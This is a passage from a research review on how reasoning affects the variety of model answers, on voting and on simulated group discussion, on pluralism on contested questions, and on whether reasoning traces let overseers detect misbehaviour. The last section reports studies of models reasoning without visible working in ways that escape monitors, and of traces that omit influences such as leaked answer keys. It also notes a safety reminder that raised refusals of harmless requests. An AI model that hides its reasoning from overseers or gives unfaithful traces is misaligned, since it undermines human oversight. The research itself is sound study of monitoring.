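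Kou and colleagues then cut complete traces at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. On a larger set of sentences with "some", the share of everyday readings was 35.8% with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. In 67.4% of the traces, the model gave the everyday reading at some early point and the literal one at the end. In 31.4%, it gave the literal reading at every point tested.

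The final figure means that full reasoning left almost no variety. With only 1.1% of all answers using the everyday reading, the average entropy per sentence cannot exceed 0.09 bits. It is less clear how much variety reasoning removed. With thinking off, 38.8% of answers used the everyday reading, so the average entropy could have been as high as 0.96 bits. But it could also have been zero, if the model always gave the everyday reading for some sentences and always gave the literal one for the rest.

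Longer reasoning also brought some models closer to one another. Across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Phi-4-reasoning, the share of everyday readings of "some" ranged from 28% to 62% at the start of the trace and from 0% to 17% at the end. Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. So did GPT-5, by 20.6 points for "some" between minimal and high effort. But thinking made two versions of DeepSeek-V4 choose the everyday reading of "some" more often, by 8.9 and 16.9 points.

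### How voting removes minority answers

Self-consistency runs a model several times on the same prompt and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning traces. The method relies on wrong answers differing from one another. If sound reasoning keeps leading to 18 while faulty reasoning leads to 12, 15 or 21, 18 can be the most common answer even if the model is wrong more than half the time.

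The same procedure discards minority answers by design. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the less common one with probability $q$. In a vote among an odd number $n$ of independent samples, that answer wins with probability

$$P_{\text{win}}=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

| How often the model gives the answer | Wins with 5 samples | Wins with 15 samples |
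|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |

When a model gives the minority answer 30% of the time, the entropy of the answers users see falls from 0.88 bits with single answers to 0.64 with a vote of five and 0.29 with a vote of fifteen. Voting does not change the model, so each new reasoning trace still has a 30% chance of ending in the minority answer.

Majority voting makes a model's answers more uniform, which is usually what the user wants for a mathematics problem. If each sample has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, a vote over fifteen samples returns it 95% of the time. But if the right answer has a 30% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 70%, voting raises the error rate from 70% to 95%. A question of taste or values may have no wrong answer, in which case voting only makes the less common view rarer.

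### Voting gains and losses in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied voting to the 16 samples per problem they had collected from the Olmo 3 models. On grade-school word problems, voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and that of the RL-Zero models by 22 to 26%, but it improved the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4%. According to the researchers, the Think model gained so little because 16 nearly identical correct answers provide no independent information. The Think model also had much less room to improve than the base model, because it already solved nearly all of these problems.

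Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids that ceiling. On algebra problems, the Think model with its trace suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. Voting improved the Think model by 7% and the RL-Zero model by 15%, and the RL-Zero model's correct outputs were twice as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues report the same pattern across the mathematics tasks and conclude that the diversity of correct outputs determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling.

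The association is real, but variety among correct outputs is unlikely to be the direct cause. A vote counts final answers, so ten different explanations of one correct answer count the same as ten identical ones. The gain from voting depends on whether a model's answers to the same problem vary. Voting cannot improve a model that always solves the same half of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. If a model instead has a 50% chance of solving each problem and its mistakes are scattered, voting will make it right nearly every time. A model whose answers vary may also explain its correct ones in more varied ways, which would produce the association.

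Voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues write that a loss of diversity amplifies the error when the dominant answer is wrong. But the base model, whose outputs were the most varied, also lost accuracy. Voting can do harm whenever the misconception is the most common answer, even if the model gives it fairly rarely.

Voting has a similar weakness when the aim is to predict human labels. Ni and colleagues compared having models state a percentage for each label with sampling ten guesses at the most likely label. Stated percentages predicted the majority label better in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons. In 95% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, however, they were better at predicting which items annotators would disagree about. Sampling repeatedly and keeping the most common answer may therefore label items more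 accurately but miss the ones that divide people.

### Keeping every sample

The alternative is to draw the same samples and keep them all. An answer that the model gives 30% of the time has an 83% chance of appearing at least once among five samples and a 99.5% chance among fifteen. If the user sees only the answer that wins the vote among fifteen samples, the chance of seeing this minority answer is 5%.

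Keeping every sample helps only if a person or program can use the extra answers. For example, a program can test 16 pieces of code and keep one that works, which is the situation pass@k measures. Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. On the HumanEval programming problems, the Olmo 3 Think model solved more than the Instruct model on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but the Instruct model solved more with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). For questions without a test, software can show each distinct answer and how often it came up, so the reader can see, for instance, that the winning answer led by ten to five.

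### Agreement in simulated groups

Samples in a vote are independent, but in a discussion each instance reads what the others have written before it answers again. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared such discussions with human ones on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of several cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". For that rule, the right cards to turn over are all those showing a vowel or an odd number.

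Shao simulated 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle by text chat. Each simulated member started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. The simulated members were instances of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its ordinary chat mode or its reasoning mode.

Estimates of the share of human groups that ended in full agreement range from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts members who never posted. Of the 45 groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% reached full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

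Shao repeated the simulations with the other members' messages hidden to find out how much of this came from the exchange. The table shows the percentage of all 100 groups that ended in full agreement and, in brackets, the percentage that agreed on a wrong answer. In the last row, neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" replace the familiar letters and numbers.

| Condition | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
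|---|---|---|
| Messages hidden | 31.0% (4.7%) | 91.0% (0%) |
| Messages visible | 87.0% (32.0%) | 100% (11.7%) |
| Reworded puzzle, messages visible | 80.0% (43.3%) | 98.7% (74.0%) |

Exchanging messages accounts for most of the agreement in chat mode, but in reasoning mode most of the agreement occurred without any exchange, because the members solved the puzzle separately and arrived at the same answer. Group agreement is sensitive to how consistent each member is. As a rough calculation, if four members independently give the same answer 75% of the time, they all agree on it in 32% of groups, and if each gives it 98% of the time, they all agree in 92%. These figures are close to the two results with messages hidden, although the real groups varied in size and their members started from different answers.

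Agreement was also a poor sign that an answer was right. On the familiar puzzle, letting members read one another's messages made agreement on a wrong answer more common in both modes. On the reworded puzzle, nearly three quarters of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not test the reworded puzzle with the messages hidden, so it is unclear whether members persuaded one another of the wrong answer or each reached it alone. The two modes may also have used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

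### Discussion of contested topics

A group has good reason to converge on a puzzle with one right answer. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that have no single right answer, on abortion, climate policy, immigration and political ideology. Each group had 25 simulated people, all run on the same small open model, who started with opinions spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for and exchanged arguments for ten rounds. As a control, the same 25 members went through ten rounds in which each read only its own previous text.

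Another model scored each member's position from −1 to 1, and the researchers measured the variance of these scores. The average variance started at 0.573 and fell after ten rounds to 0.324 without discussion and 0.113 with it. So a little over half of the drop would have happened without discussion, nearly all of it in the second round, when the simulated people first rewrote their own arguments, and discussion caused the rest. In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same members did without discussion.

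The groups' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 with discussion but fell to 0.60 without it. In 53 runs, every member who still held a position was on the same side. Of those runs, 21 ended in complete agreement, always on the most extreme position available. Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of protecting minority positions, including telling members that the number of arguments is not in itself a reason. These preserved some variance but mostly delayed its collapse by about a round.

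This experiment has no human groups, so it doesn't show that models converge more than people do on contested topics. The only available comparison is very small. Shao also simulated five classroom groups, 20 people in all, that had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the simulated members held on to their opinions more firmly than the real ones. Excess agreement may therefore be specific to certain tasks, models or ways of running the discussion. The models used by Fadel and colleagues also had no separate thinking mode, so their results don't show whether reasoning first would have slowed the convergence.

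### Conformity to a wrong majority

Reasoning makes models less likely to adopt a wrong answer because others gave it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked participants which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants gave it too about 32% of the time. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open models questions from nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. They counted how often a model switched to that answer from the one it gave alone.

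The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% of the time when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Part of this drop may reflect greater skill rather than greater independence, since reasoning also made the models better at the tasks, and they conformed less on tasks they could solve.

Reasoning also weakened the influence of group labels. With direct answers, conformity rose to 16.7% when the researchers described the majority as belonging to the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they described it as belonging to another group. With reasoning, the figures were 8.1% and 5.6%, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%.

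Resisting a majority helps only when the majority is wrong. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu and colleagues in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. A group of reasoning models might therefore spread fewer errors but also correct fewer.

A group whose members conform less can still end up less varied. In the Wason discussions, simulated members in reasoning mode depended less on one another's messages than those in chat mode, but ended up agreeing more often. In reasoning mode, 17.1% of members kept their assigned answer throughout, compared with 34.6% in chat mode. When reasoning members changed their answers, 85.6% of the changes were towards the correct cards and 37.5% were towards the current majority, with some changes counting as both.

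## What the findings mean for pluralism

Nothing of value is lost when several models solve a logic puzzle separately and agree on the right answer, but if they agree in the same way about gun control or end-of-life care, views that many people hold may never appear. How serious that is depends on what counts as a good answer to a contested question, and there is more than one sensible standard.

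### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, that is, represent different human values and perspectives. Under Overton pluralism, a single response sets out all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective on request and represents it faithfully. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

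A question about gun policy shows the difference. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights to bear arms, and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws. About 5% accepted the need for regulation but affirmed gun rights, and four other groups made up the remaining third. The table describes a good answer of each kind, along with a risk that Sorensen and colleagues identify.

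| Kind | A good answer to the gun question | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One response that explains all six viewpoints | False balance between strong and weak positions |
| Steerable | A faithful case for gun rights when the user asks for that perspective, and for stricter laws when the user asks for that one | Reducing a group to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Over 100 runs, about 61 responses for stricter laws, 5 for the mixed position and 34 for the other four | Repeating a harmful opinion because it is common |

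A model can meet one standard of pluralism and fail another. If it explains the same six viewpoints on every run, its responses don't vary, but each reader sees the full range. A model whose answers match the population's views gives each reader only one view, and most readers get the majority's. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models could cover many topics at least once without covering them in the right proportions. A fall in the spread of a model's answers is therefore direct evidence only about distributional pluralism.

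### The argument from narrowing

The worry about reasoning and public debate can be set out as an argument:

1. Reasoning concentrates a model's answers to contested questions.
2. The answers that become rare include reasonable views.
3. Many people rely on the same few models.
4. Public discussion therefore narrows.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that people adopt the views they read in a model's responses. Any step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, reasoning might remove only bad answers, or models might differ enough from one another that together they still express all the reasonable views.

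### Whether reasoning concentrates contested answers

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested five models in April 2026 on 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Each model was tested with thinking on and off, using the same weights. It gave three yes-or-no verdicts per scenario in each mode, and the majority counted as its position. Overall agreement between the models hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

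On 21 of the scenarios, at least one model disagreed with the others when thinking was off. Turning thinking on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7, out of the ten pairs that five models form. The models seem to converge on the questions where variety matters most, since these include torture, gene editing and autonomous weapons.

However, the study chose the 21 scenarios because their verdicts differed with thinking off, which exaggerates the effect. A single dissenter leaves only six of the ten pairs in agreement, so each of these scenarios started at 6 or lower and could rise to 10 with thinking on. Some increase was likely even if thinking only changed a few verdicts at random. The other 79 scenarios were unanimous with thinking off, so their agreement could only fall, and four of them split four to one with thinking on. The disputed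 scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the others lost 16, a net gain of roughly 11 pairs out of 1,000.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Agreement rose on 10 of the 21 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the change (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero.

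The models also differed in how much they reasoned, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Models that reasoned more did not always change more verdicts. Claude changed its verdict on 1% of scenarios and Qwen3.5 on 9%, but Gemini 3 Flash used 532 tokens and also changed only 1%, while GPT-5.5 used 84 and changed 6%. The study provides little evidence about variety within each model, because it took only three samples and ran three of the models at temperature 0. It also has no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the models moved towards a common human view or away from one.

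Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 experiments measured variety within a model on contested topics. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects (unrelated to the mode collapse paper of the same name). The Think line lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on these prompts, one of the largest losses across the 15 tasks, and suppressing the reasoning trace did not restore it. The researchers blame the narrow set of teacher models, which could not supply the range of perspectives that such questions call for.

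By Karouzos and colleagues' test for contradictions, however, the Think model, which reasons before answering, kept more variety of opinion than the Instruct model, which answers directly. The Think model's responses to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's no longer did. The researchers can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence.

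They also warn that statistical spread does not show how well viewpoints are represented. Sixteen responses could all favor stricter gun laws and still score as diverse if one discusses suicide, another policing and another the history of the Constitution. "Stricter laws would save lives" and "Stricter laws would not save lives" take opposite sides, but their embeddings may be very close. A model could therefore drop a viewpoint without losing much measured diversity, or look uniform while still expressing the stances that matter most.

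The evidence therefore supports the first premise much better as a claim about training than as a claim about reasoning itself. The experiments on human disagreement also support this reading, because adding a reasoning trace without changing the weights sometimes brought models closer to people and sometimes moved them further away.

### Whether reasonable views disappear

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is the best-known reply to the second premise. It examines how post-training changes answers to open-ended questions and attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity to two changes. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer responses that combine what a base model would spread over several samples. For example, a base model might answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, while the post-trained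 model explains both sides every time. On this account, readers lose nothing because a single response contains the different views.

Part of the evidence in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* comes from a judge model prompted to label each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that yes-or-no questions are too simple to test pluralism. The judge might well label a response on gun control "both" if it presented only the call for stricter laws and the mixed position, even though it would leave out four of the six viewpoints.

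Karouzos and colleagues reply that the loss of diversity is partly quality control and partly real narrowing, in proportions that depend on the task. But they could separate the two only on tasks with checkable answers, so their result doesn't show whether a longer response to a contested question includes the views that separate samples would have expressed.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested that more directly by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, and used 60 questions. Each participant wrote down their own view on three questions, rated how well eight models' responses represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The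 score for a question is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of viewpoints covered}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}$$

A response that covers only the two gun-control positions described above scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the size of its group, which gives the same response 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, so a typical response left most viewpoints uncovered. With weighting, they averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 a model would get by representing only the largest group on every question. Post-trained models evidently do not gather all reasonable views into one response, though they may behave differently on simple yes-or-no questions.

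The study's eight models include two rough pairs from the same developers, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Only the second model in each pair reasons before answering. The study did not test the same model with thinking on and off. The table shows each pair's scores in the same order, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Questions | Score | V3 → R1 | GPT-4.1 → o4-mini |
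|---|---|---|---|
| 15 political | Unweighted | 0.22 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.36 |
| 15 political | Weighted | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.38 → 0.54 |
| 45 from PRISM | Unweighted | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.40 |
| 45 from PRISM | Weighted | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.47 |

The reasoning models covered more viewpoints on the political questions and fewer on the PRISM questions, which concern matters such as work, religion and family. R1's advantage on the political questions disappears when groups are weighted by size, because R1 represented more of the small groups but sometimes missed the majority. The models in each pair had different training, and 15 questions is a small sample, so the table can't establish whether reasoning increases or reduces coverage. It does count against the idea that reasoning generally makes responses more inclusive.

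Running one model on these questions with thinking on and off would be a better test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version that makes this affordable by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the participants' ratings. On the political questions, though, the automated score for one model was 0.10 too high, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

Covering more viewpoints does not always improve a response. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in a response that people actually hold or consider defensible. If a response on gun control lists all six real viewpoints and six invented ones, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5. A long reasoning trace could help a model find neglected views, but it could also lead the model to invent some.

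Reinforcement learning can evidently broaden the range of views in a response when the reward favors breadth. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a set of reference perspectives and for not repeating themselves. On a test of whether responses expressed those perspectives, a model with 3 billion weights scored an average of 16.6 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. But the reward does not penalize unsupported views. An extra view that matches nothing in the reference set never lowers the coverage score, and it counts as unique as long as it differs from the others.

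### Balanced explanations with one recommendation

A model may discuss several views in its responses and still recommend the same action every time. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient serves their welfare and prevents harm, while releasing them respects their autonomy and treats them fairly. Twelve models advised on each case ten times at temperature 1.0, and 25 physicians made one choice per case.

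The models' explanations were fairly balanced, but their recommendations hardly varied. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, with both sides of the dilemma counting equally. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the recommendations across cases was 0 bits, so all ten recommendations were the same in at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were also no more likely to vary their recommendations on cases that divided the physicians more.

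The second premise is therefore often true of recommendations, because a model may never recommend an option that many physicians would choose. It is weaker for explanations, because a patient who reads the whole response learns the reasons for the other option. However, the 86% figure is generous, because it counts any mention of a value, even in a sentence that raises the patient's autonomy only to dismiss it. Chandak and colleagues did not compare models with thinking on and off, so their results don't show whether reasoning causes the uniform recommendations.

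Users can also narrow a response without intending to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives when the user revealed their own belief. People on opposite sides of an issue may then get different responses, so responses could still vary across the public even though each person sees fewer perspectives.

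### How alike different models are

The third premise is partly about market share, but it also depends on how similar the models are, because switching between the leading models doesn't help if they all give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' responses to the same open-ended prompts and found that average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

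These similarities are high, but it's hard to say how high. The study's randomly paired responses scored far lower, but Jiang and colleagues caution that they are not a matched baseline. Most of those pairs answer different prompts, while any two descriptions of iPhone cases will have a lot in common. People's answers to the same prompts would be a fairer baseline. The study also didn't compare the same models with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning makes their responses more alike.

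On the medical dilemmas, the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to autonomy, welfare, avoiding harm and fairness. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' weights was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians'. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 12 models and 25 physicians could have missed a moderate one. Four models gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, while the physicians as a group gave it 44%.

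So each model behaves much like one physician with firm opinions, and the variety of advice across users depends on how they are divided among models. The entropy identity applied earlier to traces and answers also applies to models and recommendations. If each model always repeats its own recommendation, all the variety comes from differences between models. With two models that give opposite advice, the entropy is 1 bit if each has half of the users, but only 0.47 bits if one has 90%. If a hospital system adopts one model for everybody, the entropy is zero. A patient who doubts one physician can ask another, but Chandak and colleagues note that patient-facing models lack this safeguard.

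Pooling models brings back some of the missing views. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, coverage rose from an average of 0.39 to 0.69, which still left out almost a third of the viewpoints. Asking a single model eight times might also produce some of that increase, but they did not test this.

The last step of the argument, from what models write to what people say, has less evidence. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a feedback loop in which models favor common patterns, people absorb them, and human expression becomes more uniform. They cite studies that found style became less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing as people began to use language models. They also suggest that step-by-step prompting may discourage intuitive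 and associative thinking, because it favors linear, explicit inference.

That suggestion is a hypothesis, and less variety in style does not establish that there is less variety in opinion. The effect on public discussion also depends on what people would have read instead. People who used to get their politics from one partisan website may meet more views in a model's response, even if it covers only two viewpoints out of six, while people who used to argue with friends of different persuasions may meet fewer.

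### Whether varied advice is desirable

People who ask for advice may have good reason to want consistency. If two patients with the same illness and the same wishes get opposite recommendations by chance, the difference doesn't reflect anybody's values. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behavior needs tight control.

Some variety is unfair. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* included ten scenarios that each came in three versions, differing only in details such as a person's race, age or nationality. With thinking on, the number of scenarios in which such details changed the verdict fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for the other two models. The counts are tiny, but if the effect is real, reasoning removed some variety that isn't worth keeping.

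However, consistency is only a virtue if the advice changes when the person's values do. Chandak and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas for three models. Rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of recommendations, compared with 3% when they reran the originals. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%, so the models responded more to values than to wording, but more than three quarters of their recommendations stayed the same.

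For personal advice, combining Overton and steerable pluralism therefore seems a better goal than matching a population. The model would explain the reasonable options to everyone, then tailor its recommendation to the individual's values. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether reasoning helps with this tailoring. They trained two small models to predict the most common survey answer in a given group, such as liberals. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after three kinds of training.

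| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating direct answers | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Imitating reasoning traces written by or with another model | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reasoning first, with rewards for correct answers | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reasoning helped only when the models learned it through rewards. No model was trained with rewards to answer directly, so the gain may come from the rewards rather than the reasoning. The task is also a limited test of pluralism, because a perfect score means giving the same answer for every liberal, including those who disagree with most other liberals. This is the stereotyping that Sorensen and colleagues warn about.

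Matching a whole population avoids that problem but reproduces the population's mistakes. If 20% of people believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model that matched them would tell one user in five to avoid it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the match to reasonable answers. With $W$ for the set of reasonable answers and $p_G(y)$ for the share of the population that gives answer $y$, the model's target would be

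$$p(y)=\frac{p_G(y)}{\sum_{y'\in W}p_G(y')}\quad\text{for } y\in W$$

and zero for everything else. This removes the vaccine error and keeps minority views on gun control in proportion. It also gives whoever defines $W$ the power to exclude an unpopular view altogether, and a view outside $W$ disappears whether or not the model reasons.

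## What a reasoning trace can tell an overseer

The models that advised on medical dilemmas usually repeated one recommendation, even on cases that divided physicians. A hospital that wanted to know why could read the model's reasoning trace. Developers and governments have a more urgent reason to read traces, because a model writing code or handling data on its own may do something harmful, and they may see signs of it in the trace before the model acts.

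### The case for reading traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that "think" in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, because an overseer can search their traces for an intent to misbehave. Actions alone often leave the intent unclear. For example, an agent that copies a customer database may be making a backup or taking data it has no permission to use. Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

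In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their traces. It called this reassuring, since a model that can't easily shape its trace is less likely to produce a misleading one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats traces as one source of evidence among several. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

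An overseer who reads one trace and concludes that it shows the model's reasons relies on three premises:

1. The trace affects the answer.
2. The trace mentions what affected the answer.
3. The trace is typical of those the model could have written for the same prompt.

Some uses of traces need fewer premises. If a trace contains a plan to take the customer data, the overseer should stop the agent whether or not the plan drives its actions. Explaining one action after the fact requires the first two premises but not the third, typicality, because only the trace the model wrote before that action matters. Typicality matters when the overseer wants to predict what the model will do next time or decide whether to deploy it.

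### Whether the trace affects the answer

A trace can affect the answer. When Chen and colleagues swapped traces between models, the accuracy of the answers depended almost entirely on which model had written the trace. But in other settings, the outcome may be largely determined before the model writes anything.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied how four open reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request. The researchers gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and recorded each model's internal activity at the first token of its trace. They then used a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier ranked a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the token itself did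 little better than chance.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the trace mostly completes a decision the model has already reached. But an outcome can be predictable and still depend on the trace, if the model's reasoning reliably leads to it. Their own tests of safety measures show that the text of a trace can change the outcome. Adding a short safety reminder at the start of Olmo 3's trace cut its compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%, so the reminder made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

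The traces that models write themselves had less effect. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. With thinking on, no model was consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The researchers also looked at apparent changes of mind, where a trace leans towards refusing and then towards helping, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one. To measure the effect of a change, they cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 responses from each point. In 71% to 92% of cases, the change made no statistically significant difference. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of responses were already going the same way. An overseer who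 reads a hesitant trace may therefore overestimate how likely the model was to respond differently. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

How much a trace influences the answer also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct step-by-step solutions from three small models. They replaced one step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was then wrong, they generally counted the model as having followed the error. The table shows how often that happened, along with Gemma's ordinary accuracy on each set of questions.

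| Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma followed the error | Llama | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On word problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step, so the written steps could not have determined its answer. On hard reasoning tasks, it often followed the error. This comparison mixes difficulty with type of error, because the false steps in the word problems were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other two sets were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tried wrong numbers on a hard set of multistep arithmetic problems, where Gemma followed them 64.5% of the time. It followed misleading statements in the word problems only 6.5% of the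 time.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. On the same multistep arithmetic, misleading statements succeeded only 18.6% of the time, so an error has much more influence when it enters the calculation directly. The effect of difficulty may also be smaller than the table suggests. Two people who checked a random sample of Gemma's responses judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the word problems.

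The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained to reason, followed fewer of the inserted errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work, which they trace to reinforcement learning. But it is one of the smaller models that learned by imitating R1's outputs rather than through reinforcement learning. Jia and Mu also inserted the errors into the steps it wrote after its reasoning trace, when it may already have worked out the answer.

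According to Jia and Mu, the trace has little bearing on the answer on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step before an overseer can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is less serious for agents, because even if the model commits to a wrong step early, an overseer can hold back its action until someone has read the whole trace.

The concern about easy tasks will probably grow, because tasks that are hard for one model may be easy for its successors. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by a team at OpenAI, found that models reason better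 without a trace when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. An overseer can therefore no longer assume that a difficult action required visible reasoning, although the traces a model does write may still contribute to its answers.

### Whether the trace mentions what affected the answer

A trace may influence an answer and still omit something else that influenced it. To test for this, researchers can add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. One hint said that a professor favored a wrong answer, and another said that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint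 suggested. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
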